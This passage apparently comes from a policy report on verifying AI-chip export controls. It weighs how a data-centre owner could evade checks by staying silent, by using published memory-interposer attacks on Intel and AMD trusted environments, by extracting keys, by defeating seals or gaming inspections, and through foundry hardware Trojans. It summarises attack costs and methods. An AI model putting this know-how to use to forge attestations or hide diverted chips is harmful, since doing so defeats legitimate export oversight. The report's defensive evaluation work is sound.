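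These leaks are mainly a privacy problem for customers. Tampering with the order of commands could matter more to BIS, since a monitor that relies on the driver might produce a misleading record of what the GPU did. But nobody has shown that an administrator can use this to hide a training job.

### Saying nothing

The administrator may not need any of these attacks, because an owner who has moved a chip to Shanghai can just make sure BIS never gets a useful reply.

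| What the administrator does | What BIS sees | Innocent explanation | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never installs the monitoring agent | Nothing, and only a registry shows that a chip is missing | The chip is still in storage | A deadline for the first reply |
| Blocks the traffic | Replies stop | A network failure | Replies from other chips at the site, or a visit |
| Adds delay | Replies too slow to exclude China | Congestion | Repeated measurements from several landmarks |
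| Reports the chip as broken | A notice, then silence | The chip is broken | The chip itself |

If BIS punishes owners for incriminating replies but ignores missing ones, a smuggler has no reason to spend money on forging a signature, and better cryptography only makes not replying more attractive. For the check to deter anyone, a guilty owner must face about the same penalty for not replying as for replying truthfully.

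Chips that haven't been diverted sometimes fail to reply too, so the strength of silence as evidence of diversion depends on how reliable honest owners' networks are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 exported chips have been diverted and none of those 100 replies. If 5% of the other 9,900 also miss a check, BIS has 595 silent chips, of which only about one in six is diverted. If just 0.1% miss it, with the same cryptography, BIS has about 110 silent chips, of which roughly nine in ten are diverted.

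BIS can reduce false alarms by waiting before it acts on a chip's silence, because most network failures are short. A two-week grace period would give a smuggler a two-week head start, which seems tolerable for a chip that may run for years. Some false alarms would remain, since a damaged cable could cut off a whole site for longer. But thousands of chips that stop responding together look different from 72 that stop while their neighbours still respond, and one visit could establish whether the whole site's chips are still there.

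The response to a chip's silence after the grace period matters as much as the period's length. If silence leads to an inspection, a false alarm takes up an inspector's time, and BIS is too short of money to inspect hundreds of chips at once. If the chip shuts itself down instead, a false alarm could stop an honest company's work because of somebody else's network failure. A hostile outsider could also trigger the shutdown by cutting the data centre's connection. Automatic shutdown is therefore hard to justify where connections are unreliable, even though it would hurt a smuggler most.

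Verification also needs a rule for chips reported as broken. If a site that normally replaces about 45 chips a year reported another 72 as broken, the total of 117 would be hard to explain, but another 10 could easily be bad luck. Even collecting the broken chips might not confirm the report, because a dead chip can't sign a challenge and an inspector would have to rely on markings that a smuggler may be able to forge.

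Some legitimate data centres have no internet connection, for instance because they handle military or banking data. Their chips would never answer a remote challenge, so BIS could learn nothing from their silence. BIS could require an owner to declare the isolation before export and accept scheduled visits, during which an inspector would bring a landmark server inside and time the chips' responses. The chips would still go unchecked in the months between visits. The requirements would also have to be demanding enough that a smuggler wouldn't choose isolation just to escape the remote checks.

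## Laboratory attacks by an owner who can open the machine

An owner who opens the server can leave it switched off for a month, swap its memory modules or slow down the connections between its parts. Varying the supply voltage may make a security check malfunction, and chilling the memory makes it hold data for longer after the power goes off. The owner can also ruin a few servers while learning these attacks.

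Published experiments have used only a little of the owner's physical access. In the four most relevant ones, from 2025 and 2026, researchers attached an interposer to the server's CPU memory without opening a GPU.

### Four attacks on server memory

Memory modules sit outside the processor, so a TEE has to encrypt whatever it stores in them. Intel has two kinds of TEE: the older SGX, which protects individual programs, and TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. On PCs, SGX could encrypt only 512 MB of memory. "TEE.fail", a poster by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, explains that extending this to 1 TB on servers required weaker encryption. The server version is deterministic, so the same data stored in the same place always produces the same ciphertext. It also has no freshness check, so the processor can't detect when it is reading an older version of the data.

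WireTap (2025), from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, exploited the first of these weaknesses on servers with DDR4 memory. The researchers used the interposer only to record encrypted traffic, which they matched against a dictionary of known patterns to recover the secret key that an SGX machine uses to sign its attestations. The machine was in "fully trusted status" at the time, they told SecurityWeek. They used second-hand electronics and had the key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

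The interposer in Battering RAM (2025) interfered with traffic between the processor and memory instead of just recording it. It cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers built it with British colleagues. It misdirected the processor's memory requests, which gave the researchers read and write access to data that SGX was supposed to protect. SecurityWeek reported that it also broke AMD's SEV-SNP. The same group's 2024 attack, BadRAM, needed only $10 of equipment, but Intel and AMD were able to fix that one in software.

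WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on DDR4 memory, but the AMD processors in the H100 server that Gu and colleagues studied use the newer DDR5. TEE.fail extended the listening attack to DDR5 in October 2025. Earlier research had put the cost of this kind of set-up at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built the one for TEE.fail for under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attacker must also control the operating system, which the owner already does. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reproduces a description of TEE.fail as a "three-minute attack", which presumably excludes preparation time.

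TEE.fail extracted an Intel attestation key by observing a single signing operation. SGX and TDX depend on the same Intel-signed component, so the key let the researchers sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer, with no TEE running. The machine had all of Intel's updates, so requiring the latest firmware, which should stop Fabricked, does not stop TEE.fail.

The result on AMD's newest server processors was narrower. The team extracted signing keys from a common encryption library running inside a confidential virtual machine, but not AMD's own attestation key. Such a signing key could still help an owner, because the relay attack on attested connections requires a key from inside the virtual machine.

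The DDRop attack exploits the missing freshness check. Its interposer drops selected writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data that the attacker has chosen. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 of parts per device in a batch of ten, excluding research and assembly. The attack requires one brief visit to the server to install the interposer, and the rest can be done through software. The interposer runs at full memory speed, which makes it harder to notice than earlier DDR5 interposers that had to slow the memory down.

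On Intel TDX, the team used DDRop in two ways. They switched another customer's virtual machine into a debugging mode, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, and could then read its memory. They also launched an altered virtual machine of their own and replaced its measurement with that of an approved one, after which the processor signed a valid report containing the false measurement. The first attack works only in TDX's default mode, but the second also works in the stricter mode that Intel offers as an option. The second matters more to BIS because it lets an owner lie about the owner's own software.

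| Attack | Memory | Equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Second-hand electronics | Extracted an Intel SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Read and changed protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an attestation key valid for Intel SGX and TDX |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Forged the measurement in an Intel TDX report |

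These prices don't include the months of expert work behind each attack, but someone copying an attack could skip most of that work. The DDRop team has published its board designs and firmware, and SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* says that the TEE.fail team released schematics too.

### Where the trust chain broke

All four attacks break link 5, the CPU environment that the GPU's protected mode depends on. None of them extracted the GPU's identity key from its fuses or forged a GPU report.

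TEE.fail got past Nvidia's attestation by presenting a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. The attack used dstack, a toolkit for running applications in TDX virtual machines, and the attackers already controlled the TDX side of the attestation. Two applications, a programming notebook and a chatbot interface, then passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE protection. The GPU report couldn't show that the GPU was attached to this particular virtual machine, and the evidence that was supposed to show it came from the CPU.

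The owner of the Malaysian GPU could send the GPU's genuine report along with a forged one about the virtual machine and undercount GPU hours, as with Fabricked. A verifier that records which GPU belongs with which processor would catch a report borrowed from another server, but it wouldn't catch this attack, because the GPU is already in the right server.

Location claims hold up better because none of the four attacks lets a decoy produce a signature from the GPU's own key, so a landmark can still check location by timing such a signature. The design in IAPS's memo is more vulnerable, because an owner with an interposer could perhaps copy the CPU's temporary keys to a decoy near the landmark.

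Intel and AMD regard DDRop, like the earlier interposer attacks, as outside their threat models. Intel declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public vulnerability catalogue, but noted that the stricter memory mode on its newer processors offers some protection against Battering RAM's method. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no update to the processor's internal code could change how existing CPUs encrypt memory. DDRop has no simple software fix either, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, though its effect on AMD is more limited. SecurityWeek's article on TEE.fail mentions advisories from Intel and AMD but none from Nvidia.

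Intel plans to phase out SGX, though apparently for commercial reasons. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that the company will concentrate on TDX, with better attestation and a trusted connection between virtual machines and other devices. Intel has given no dates and will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. A trusted connection might make it harder to pass off a distant GPU as a local one. But if the CPU signs the statement that the connection is genuine, an owner who has the CPU's signing key could presumably forge it.

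### Reading a key out of silicon

The owner would have to extract the GPU's device identity key to make a decoy that can impersonate the GPU. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls preventing this extraction the main security issue for location checks that run on the chip, and says it is unclear how well Nvidia has secured the key in the H100.

Tee and Happel name two instruments that could potentially extract the key. A focused ion beam can cut and rewire circuits at microscopic scale, and a laser scanning microscope can reveal what transistors are doing from the light they reflect. They cite one paper for each instrument, but neither paper demonstrates extracting a key from a data-centre GPU. The ion beam paper concerns defences for a RISC-V processor core. The H100's security processors also use RISC-V, according to Gu and colleagues, but a shared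 instruction set is very little evidence of how hard the silicon is to probe.

Optical attacks are worth taking seriously because of how manufacturers mount fast chips. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* explains that most of them sit face down in the package, with the bare back of the silicon facing up. Near-infrared light passes through silicon. Once attackers have taken off the package's lid and made the chip thinner, they can observe its transistors from behind. Designers usually put protective meshes in the metal layers on the opposite side, which this method leaves untouched.

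Laboratory attacks have worked on some of AMD's field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the customer configures after purchase. A bulletin from September 2026 describes a researcher who recovered part of an encrypted configuration file from an older "7-series" FPGA without touching the circuits. A separate team had already used optical probing on the same family to reconstruct complete circuit designs. AMD said both attacks were outside the threat model.

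An H100 would probably be harder to attack this way than an AMD 7-series chip. The 7-series is made on a 28-nanometre process and the H100 on a 4-nanometre one, so a spot of light of the same size covers many more transistors on the H100. The H100 can also draw 700 watts, and its cooler covers the surface that the attacker needs to see. An owner who controls the power and cooling may be able to get around this by running only the small part of the chip that handles the key. Opening the package is also likely to destroy the GPU, which is a much bigger problem for some attacks than for others.

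Nobody has published an extraction of the identity key from an H100, a B200 or any other data-centre AI chip. This is limited evidence of safety, because suitable chips are expensive to destroy, Nvidia doesn't publish their layouts, and an intelligence agency that succeeded would keep it secret. An attacker may not need a microscope. Researchers recovered the root seed of an older AMD processor using software alone, and AMD has patched a separate physical attack that could have let an attacker run code on its security processor. A comparable flaw in the GPU's security processor, which has access to the identity key, could let an attacker extract the key at much lower cost.

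How long an attacker could use a stolen key would depend on which key it was. The H100's report-signing key depends partly on its firmware, so an attacker who had only that key probably couldn't use it after BIS required a firmware update that changed the measurements. An attacker who had the fused secret from which that key is derived could derive the new key too. Neither Nvidia nor BIS can replace the fused secret, so if they discovered the theft, they could only revoke the GPU's certificate.

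### Does opening one machine help with the next?

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) argues that physical attacks are extremely difficult to carry out at scale. It proposes the scattered licence-checking circuits that Ansari questioned, which would force an attacker to make thousands of high-precision edits to unlock each chip. The main adversary in its threat model is a secret project with about $1 billion to spend. It treats a state that openly attacks the chips as a more ambitious case.

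The risk of damaging the chip could matter more than the budget. Ansari discusses a version with 10,000 circuits per chip. If the attacker had to edit every circuit, and each edit had a 0.1% chance of ruining the chip, only about one chip in 22,000 would survive. At 0.01% per edit, more than a third would survive. A moderate improvement in technique could therefore make a hopeless attack practical. Nobody has published the real failure rate. The calculation also assumes that the attacker finds no shortcut, such as a stolen licence-signing key.

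O'Gara and colleagues offer two more reasons to doubt that attacks will spread. AI chips last around three years, and a new generation comes out every two, so attackers have limited time to find a flaw. Manufacturers could also vary their designs, so that a successful attack would affect only a fraction of chips.

The interposer attacks don't fit the first argument well, since TEE.fail worked on AMD's newest server processors about a year after they went on sale. Varied designs would be a real obstacle for someone who has to unlock every chip, but they help much less if the verifier accepts reports from any of ten designs and one false report is enough, because the attacker can pick the weakest design.

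The opposing argument is that an attacker may have to open only one machine, since they can use an extracted key to sign on behalf of other machines. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated an extreme case on Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million. All the computers that validated its transactions shared one master key, so extracting it from one of them gave the team access to the whole network's secrets. A licensing scheme that put the same secret in every AI chip would have the same weakness.

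If every chip has its own key, how much an owner can fake with one extracted key depends on whether the verifier notices reuse. Suppose the Malaysian data centre has 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers, and BIS wants a usage report from each server. If the verifier checks only that the signatures are valid, the owner can open one server, extract its Intel key and use it to sign 1,250 false reports.

Now suppose BIS keeps a registry of server identities and accepts only one report per identity in each round. The owner's first false report gets through and the other 1,249 fail. To falsify them all, the owner has to extract 1,250 keys.

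Even with that many keys, the fraud would be cheap. If each server took two hours, five technicians could finish the job in about 12 weeks. At $50 an hour, their labour would cost $125,000, or $12.50 per GPU, for GPUs that sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. Fitting every server with a DDRop board instead would cost about $200,000 in parts, and each forged report would come from the correct processor, exactly once. The registry does make the fraud harder to hide, because five people would know about it and 1,250 servers would have to go offline.

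The same registry could be decisive for GPU keys. Suppose the owner wants to run 72 of the GPUs in Shanghai while decoys answer for them in Malaysia. With the registry, each key can cover only its own GPU, so if extraction always destroys the chip, the owner has no working GPU left to smuggle under that key. Without the registry, the owner could destroy one GPU and use its key to answer for all 72.

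If half the chips survived extraction, the owner would have to open about 144 to get 72 working GPUs and their keys. Decoys could also respond in place of the chips that failed, if the owner had extracted those chips' keys first, so BIS wouldn't see a suspicious number of failures.

| Attack | Needed if the verifier ignores reuse | Needed if it accepts each identity once |
|---|---|---|
| False usage reports for 1,250 servers, with extracted CPU keys | 1 key | 1,250 keys |
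| The same reports, with DDRop | 1 board | 1,250 boards |
| Hiding 72 moved GPUs, if extraction leaves them working | 1 key | 72 keys |
| Hiding 72 moved GPUs, if extraction destroys them | 1 key and 1 lost GPU | Impossible by this method |
| Stealing a model that any approved machine may receive | 1 key | 1 key |

The registry therefore limits attacks that use one key for many machines. It doesn't stop the attack in the last row, where the thief needs to pass as an approved machine only once. It also can't expose a clone if the original doesn't reply. BIS would know something was wrong if it received two replies from the same identity in one round, but an owner with the original GPU in Shanghai has a strong reason to keep it from replying.

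In response to TEE.fail, some blockchain services have adopted or are building stricter lists, which include only particular CPUs that they know are in physically secure places. Intel similarly suggests that owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. Such a list would stop the Malaysian owner from buying an old server elsewhere and signing with its key. But every CPU on BIS's list would be in the suspect's own building, so BIS would still need a way to tell whether anyone had opened the servers, such as sealed enclosures or surprise inspections.

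## Tests of tamper-resistant and tamper-evident hardware

An interposer attack requires someone to open the server. A regulator could try to prevent this, or at least ensure that it can be detected afterwards. Designers have proposed two ways to protect an AI chip from its owner. One is to seal the chip in an enclosure that responds to tampering. The other is to leave the chip exposed but build in so many locks that removing them would probably ruin it.

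### A sealed box or thousands of locks

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of FlexHEG in which a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second processor, later called the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the chip and the outside world, where it can read or block data and instructions passing in either direction and encrypt whatever leaves. To limit the size of a training run, for example, it could count the chip's calculations and stop passing on results when the count reached the limit. Governments could later change the rules by updating the processor's software, but only if an agreed number of them signed the update.

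The enclosure protects the guarantee processor from the owner. Petrie and Aarne suggest running fine conductors through the walls and measuring their electrical properties, which would change if someone drilled through the enclosure. Other sensors would detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes in temperature or voltage, and a battery would keep them running while the chip was unplugged.

If the sensors detected an intruder, the unit could erase its secret keys, which would leave the owner with a working chip that couldn't sign anything. The unit could also destroy the chip, perhaps by discharging capacitors into its circuits.

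James Petrie, who worked on FlexHEG, proposed the scattered locks in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Each lock is a small circuit that controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as addition or routing data. When the chip powers on, each circuit has a usage allowance of zero and generates a random number. An outside authority signs a licence for that number, and the circuit checks the signature before raising its allowance. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the circuit stops working when none is left. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of a chip like the H100.

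An attacker who gets into a FlexHEG enclosure without triggering a sensor defeats all of its protection, whereas defeating one of Petrie's circuits gains the attacker almost nothing. Petrie's main design also contains no secret to steal, because checking a signature requires only a public key. However, his circuits only stop a chip from running without a licence, and BIS can't use them to find out what the chip is doing. The manufacturer also has to design the circuits into the chip from the start, while an enclosure could be fitted around an existing chip. Ansari favours the enclosure for international verification, but warns that nobody has published how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip.

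### Heat, repairs and false alarms

Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which makes it difficult to seal. Petrie and Aarne describe two places to put the enclosure wall. It can run between the chip and its cooler, but then it has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. It can also surround the cooler, but then air or liquid has to pass through the wall. They suggest filling the openings with metal foam, which would block a straight path for a probe, or keeping the liquid in a closed loop that transfers its heat to another loop at the wall.

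A larger enclosure is easier to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip, but it also contains more parts that can fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate of 0.45% of GPUs a year. At that rate, technicians would have to open about 3.5% of sealed eight-GPU servers, or 28% of sealed 72-GPU racks, each year to replace a GPU. Spare GPUs inside each rack would avoid some of these visits. Lesser faults are much more common. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Any fault that requires opening the enclosure also gives the owner a chance to pass off tampering as maintenance.

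The guarantee processor must keep up with the traffic it checks. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its own memory and up to 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring GPUs, but only about 128 gigabytes a second with the wider network. Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend starting with the network card, which another company could replace without redesigning the GPU. A monitor on the network card would miss data that GPUs exchange over their direct links. It might get that data by reading the GPUs' memory, but Nvidia's protected mode currently blocks other companies' devices from doing so.

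False alarms matter much more if the enclosure destroys its contents. If one enclosure in 1,000 had a false alarm each year, a site with 10,000 individually sealed GPUs would lose about ten a year, which is tolerable next to the 45 or so it replaces each year anyway. If the site sealed whole racks instead, the average loss would be the same, but the site would lose 72 GPUs at once about every seven years.

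In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues were building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne proposed a project to develop a tamper-evident enclosure for data-centre chips and have outsiders attack it. They estimated this would take 2 to 10 person-years. Researchers have been attacking smaller and simpler devices for decades.

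### The certified box and its uncertified software

The closest precedent for the FlexHEG enclosure is the IBM 4758, a card that banks used to protect the keys for their cash machines. It cost about $4,000 and was the first device of its kind to reach level 4, the highest in the US government's standard for tamper resistance. University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* (2001) describes its defences. Four overlapping layers of zigzag conductors surrounded the electronics. The conductors were embedded in a material similar to their own, so anyone who tried to remove it would probably break one. The card also erased its keys if it detected X-rays or became very cold, since chilled memory keeps its contents for minutes without power.

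In November 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton at Cambridge published a way to extract keys from the card without touching its tamper protections, using a flaw in the banking software that IBM supplied with it. The attacker had to be a bank insider with certain permissions, and needed about 20 minutes of access to the card, a day or more of computation elsewhere and $995 of equipment. IBM had known about this type of attack for almost a year. It replied that banks' other precautions would make the attack infeasible in practice, and released a fix on 5 February 2002.

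IBM also said that the attack didn't affect the card's certification, and researchers at the University of Cambridge agreed. The hardware had passed at level 4, but nobody had validated the banking software. This is worrying for FlexHEG, because its guarantee processor would probably need more complicated software to recognise different kinds of AI work under rules that can change. IBM's defence would also be much weaker in the Malaysian data centre, because the suspect would be responsible for the precautions.

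Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale in April 2025 and knew of no public break of any of them. But a hardware expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said that researchers had broken the security of every such module they obtained. Both claims could be true if few researchers have obtained level 4 devices, whose makers publish little about their defences. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures, but they can't estimate the cost per device.

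The 4758's physical design would also be hard to adapt to AI chips. The 4758 plugged into a slot that supplied at most 25 watts, so it gave off little enough heat for IBM to encase the electronics in a solid block. A B200 gives off nearly 50 times as much heat.

### A prize for breaking a chip

The RP2350 is a small, cheap microcontroller that Raspberry Pi released in August 2024. Its defences include detectors for glitches, the brief disturbances that attackers use to make a chip skip a security check. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that the company offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the chip within a month. Nobody did, and the company then doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. It received four valid entries and paid $20,000 for each. Hextree, a security company that Raspberry Pi had hired separately, found a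 fifth attack.

| Method | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|
| Interrupting the power to the chip's permanent memory | Debugging access, and through it the secret |
| Voltage glitch | Ability to run unapproved code |
| Laser pulse | Ability to run unapproved code |
| Electromagnetic pulses (Hextree) | Access to locked memory |
| Focused ion beam | A nearly complete reading of the permanent memory |

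All five attacks needed physical access. Elektor's *RP2350 A4 Stepping* reports that a revised chip fixed the first four in the table. Conference slides by Muench (2025), who found the voltage attack, list no fix for the ion beam attack.

Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated the effectiveness of its glitch detectors, the difficulty of causing several precisely timed faults, and the cost of a laser attack. Petrie's scattered circuits rely on some of the same defences, including glitch detectors and random timing. Hextree found that an attacker could measure the RP2350's random delays from outside the chip, so random timing may protect each of Petrie's circuits less than he hopes. But Hextree's attack needed only two well-timed faults, while an attack on Petrie's chip might need thousands. The contest therefore weakens his case that each circuit is hard to attack much more than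 it weakens his case for using many circuits.

The ion-beam result matters more for stored keys. The RP2350 keeps its secrets in antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage makes permanent. IOActive, the security company behind this attack, believes the attack would work on all antifuse memories, but the company hadn't tested any others. If a GPU stores its identity key this way, the key may be easier to read than its manufacturer assumes. However, the H100's circuits are far smaller, and contestants could ruin as many RP2350s as they liked. Petrie's main design has no secret key to read, but one of his backup versions keeps keys in antifuses.

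Raspberry Pi's next contest for the RP2350 began in July 2025 and offered $20,000 for an attack that recovers information from the chip's encryption by measuring side effects such as power use. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) reports that nobody had won after almost six months, so the company made the contest easier by letting contestants switch off one of the defences. *Raspberry Pi Relaxes the Rules for Its RP2040 Hacking Challenge* gives the new deadline as 30 April 2026. Almost six months without a winner is encouraging, but the chip might also have seemed secure after the first month of the earlier contest. A chip key that could be used to hide a rack of GPUs would be worth far more than $20,000, so real attackers might try harder than the contestants.

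### Seals that open in under a minute

A seal on the server's case would be much cheaper than a FlexHEG enclosure. Roger Johnston's team, first at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne, spent years testing seals. They counted a seal as defeated only if they could open it and reseal or replace it without inspectors noticing during the usual inspection. Johnston and Garcia report in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* that in the 1990s they defeated all 94 seals they studied, in times ranging from 3 seconds to 125 minutes.

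Johnston, Warner and colleagues had studied 244 seals in detail by 2006. *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006) reports that one practised person with simple tools, using the fastest attack on each seal, took an average of 1.4 minutes and a median of 43 seconds. The most expensive seals cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but each extra dollar added only about 0.3 seconds of resistance.

Suppose BIS put an average seal on each of the 1,250 servers in the Malaysian data centre. The key-extraction fraud in the previous section takes two hours a server, or 2,500 hours in total. Defeating the seals would add about 29 hours, or just over 1%.

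That is probably too pessimistic if the inspectors are good. Johnston and colleagues found simple, inexpensive countermeasures for 60% of the attacks, often just a change in how people install or inspect the seal. But inspectors need practice with attacked seals, and few organisations provide it. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) describes a test in which 71 tamper-detection experts examined food packages, some of which a student had tampered with using simple methods. The experts did no better than guessing. Server cases differ from food packages, but the result gives little reason to assume that an inspector will recognise tampering.

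Johnston's team also designed what they call "anti-evidence" seals. An ordinary seal has to preserve a sign of tampering until the inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to remove that sign. An anti-evidence seal instead holds a secret code and erases it when somebody opens the container, so the intruder has no sign to remove. One prototype used $8 of parts and left an intruder with a 1 in 169 chance of guessing the right code. FlexHEG could work the same way. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each unit regularly send a signal that all is well, which a unit without its keys couldn't do. But no electronic seal can reliably distinguish a dead battery from tampering, so BIS would face the same doubts as it does about a chip reported broken.

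### What a random inspection can find

BIS doesn't have to examine every chip. Suppose a fraction *f* of a large fleet has been altered, an inspector examines *n* chips chosen at random, and the inspector recognises each altered chip with probability *r*. The chance of catching at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1 - fr)^n$$

If the owner has altered 1% of the chips and the inspector examines 300 at random, the chance that the sample includes an altered chip is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the inspector recognises tampering only half the time, the chance of detection falls to about 78%, and the inspector would have to examine roughly 600 chips to bring it back to 95%. A sample of 300 works about as well for a fleet of 100,000 chips as for one of 10,000.

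The 78% figure assumes that the inspector has an independent 50% chance of spotting each altered chip. But an owner would probably alter them all in the same way, and an inspector who doesn't know the method could miss every one. If there is a 50% chance that the inspector knows the method, and an inspector who knows it always recognises it, the chance of detection is 48%, and sampling more chips can't raise it above 50%.

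False alarms also limit the method. An inspector who guesses at random would flag half the altered chips, but also half the unaltered ones. If an inspector spots half of the altered chips and wrongly flags just 1% of the unaltered ones, a draw of 300 would produce about three false alarms and an average of 1.5 real finds. Before accusing anyone, BIS would therefore need a laboratory that could take suspicious chips apart.

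The calculation also assumes an accurate registry, a random draw and an owner who produces every chip on demand. If the owner keeps altered chips off the registry, the inspector will never draw them. Examining all eight GPUs in each of 38 servers would save time and still cover about 300 chips, but if the altered ones are together in 1% of the servers, the chance of finding any is only 32%. Choosing 300 chips individually would mean opening about 270 of the 1,250 servers.

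Letting the owner excuse chips from testing is just as damaging. Suppose the owner may withhold up to three of the 300 chips drawn by saying they are broken or away for repair. A draw contains three altered chips on average, so the owner can withhold all the altered ones about 65% of the time.

| Inspection of a fleet with 1% altered chips | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 300 random chips, perfect recognition | 95% |
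| 300 random chips, each altered one recognised half the time | 78% |
| 300 random chips, even chance that inspectors know the method | 48% |
| 300 random chips, perfect recognition, owner may withhold three | 35% |
| 38 whole servers, perfect recognition, altered chips kept together | 32% |

Chips that have left the country are easier to detect. If 72 of the 10,000 GPUs are in Shanghai, a random sample of 300 from the registry has about an 89% chance of including at least one of them, and the inspector only has to notice that it is missing. To avoid detection, the owner would need a convincing substitute or a plausible explanation for its absence.

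### Nuclear safeguards and the owner who doesn't hide

Ansari bases the case for tamper evidence on a comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines seals with nuclear material accounting, site visits, remote monitoring, environmental sampling and satellite imagery. A state that wants to cheat has to get past all of these. Data centres could combine checks similarly, and Petrie and Aarne point out that data centres typically have cameras already.

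Tamper evidence is easier for an importing country to accept than a mechanism for disabling chips from abroad. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects states with their consent and can't shut down their reactors remotely. Malaysia might reasonably agree to inspections of its data centres but refuse to let a foreign government disable them.

Johnston (2001) judged in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management* that most current seals were highly vulnerable to quick, simple attacks and that few seemed designed for disarmament. None of the 244 seals that his team had studied by 2006 required a high-tech attack, and 19% of them had some role in nuclear safeguards. Any deterrence in the nuclear system must therefore come largely from the other checks and from the consequences for a state that gets caught.

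An overt adversary has already accepted that consequence. Suppose inspectors visit once a year, and the owner opens every server the day after they leave. The owner gets up to a year of unrestricted use, about a third of the three-year working life that O'Gara and colleagues give for an AI chip. If each unit regularly signalled that it was intact, BIS would learn of the tampering within days, but the chips would keep running. To stop them, BIS would need enclosures that destroy their contents or licences that expire, such as Petrie's, which would last a few days.

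Against a covert adversary, tamper evidence still looks like the better choice, because frequent random inspections can make up for mediocre seals and a false alarm leads to an extra visit rather than the loss of a GPU. Raspberry Pi paid $80,000 in prizes to people who broke its chip, and learned that the chip was easier to break than it had thought. A similar prize for opening a dummy FlexHEG enclosure undetected would be a cheap way to test the design before anyone attached real enclosures to thousands of GPUs.

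## Evidence on compromised manufacturers and verifiers

A tamper-evident enclosure does not protect against the company that built it. Hostile programs, administrators and owners have to get past the checks in the trust chain. A compromised manufacturer holds the root of trust on which those checks depend, so they can all pass even when the claim being verified is false. For example, if a corrupt employee at Nvidia's enrolment authority certifies a fake GPU, its signatures will be valid and its certificates will lead back to Nvidia's root. A compromised verifier can report a wrong result without any fake hardware.

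| Case | What is false | Why the checks still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden change to the design or silicon | The chip does something its specification leaves out | The GPU measures its firmware, not its circuits |
| Copied or leaked signing key | The signer is not the one the certificate names | The signature is mathematically valid |
| Malicious firmware update | The approved firmware is harmful | The company that signs the update also publishes the approved hashes |
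| Dishonest landmark server or registry | The response time, the permitted site or the owner | The chip's signature vouches for none of these |
| Verifier that spies or disables chips | The stated purpose of the check | The check works exactly as designed |

Because the US government has legal power over Nvidia, BIS has most to fear from a thief or a corrupt employee, while Chinese officials have more to fear from that legal power.

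### Circuits that the design doesn't show

Nvidia designs its GPUs, but TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, manufactures most of them. A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs. The designer sends the foundry a layout, a file that describes the shape and position of every circuit. Someone who alters that file in transit or at the foundry can add a hardware Trojan, which is a hidden malicious circuit.

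*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated a hardware backdoor in a real chip. The researchers added a tiny hidden circuit to an open-source processor and had the chip made. An ordinary program using the right trigger could then give itself the processor's highest privileges. A varied set of test programs never activated the circuit, so normal testing would probably have missed it.

*Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2021) describes an experiment closer to the problem of attestation. The 65-nanometre test chip contained four encryption circuits, each with a Trojan that leaked the circuit's secret key through small changes in power use. The Trojans worked in every sample tested. Perez and Pagliarini calculate that one person inside a foundry could insert such a Trojan in little over an hour, without understanding the rest of the design.

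If someone did the same to the circuit that uses a GPU's identity key, an owner who knew about it might be able to read the key from outside the package. The owner would then have both the key and a working GPU to smuggle, which physical extraction may not allow.

Designers can try to leave less room for such changes. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* reports on a contest that used a 7-nanometre process, much closer to the 4-nanometre process of the H100. Four teams totalling 23 designers hardened a set of layouts before manufacture, and three attackers tried to insert Trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts had at least some exploitable weaknesses.

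Nobody has published evidence of a Trojan in a commercial AI chip, but this is less reassuring because there is no good way to find one.

### What a microscope can find

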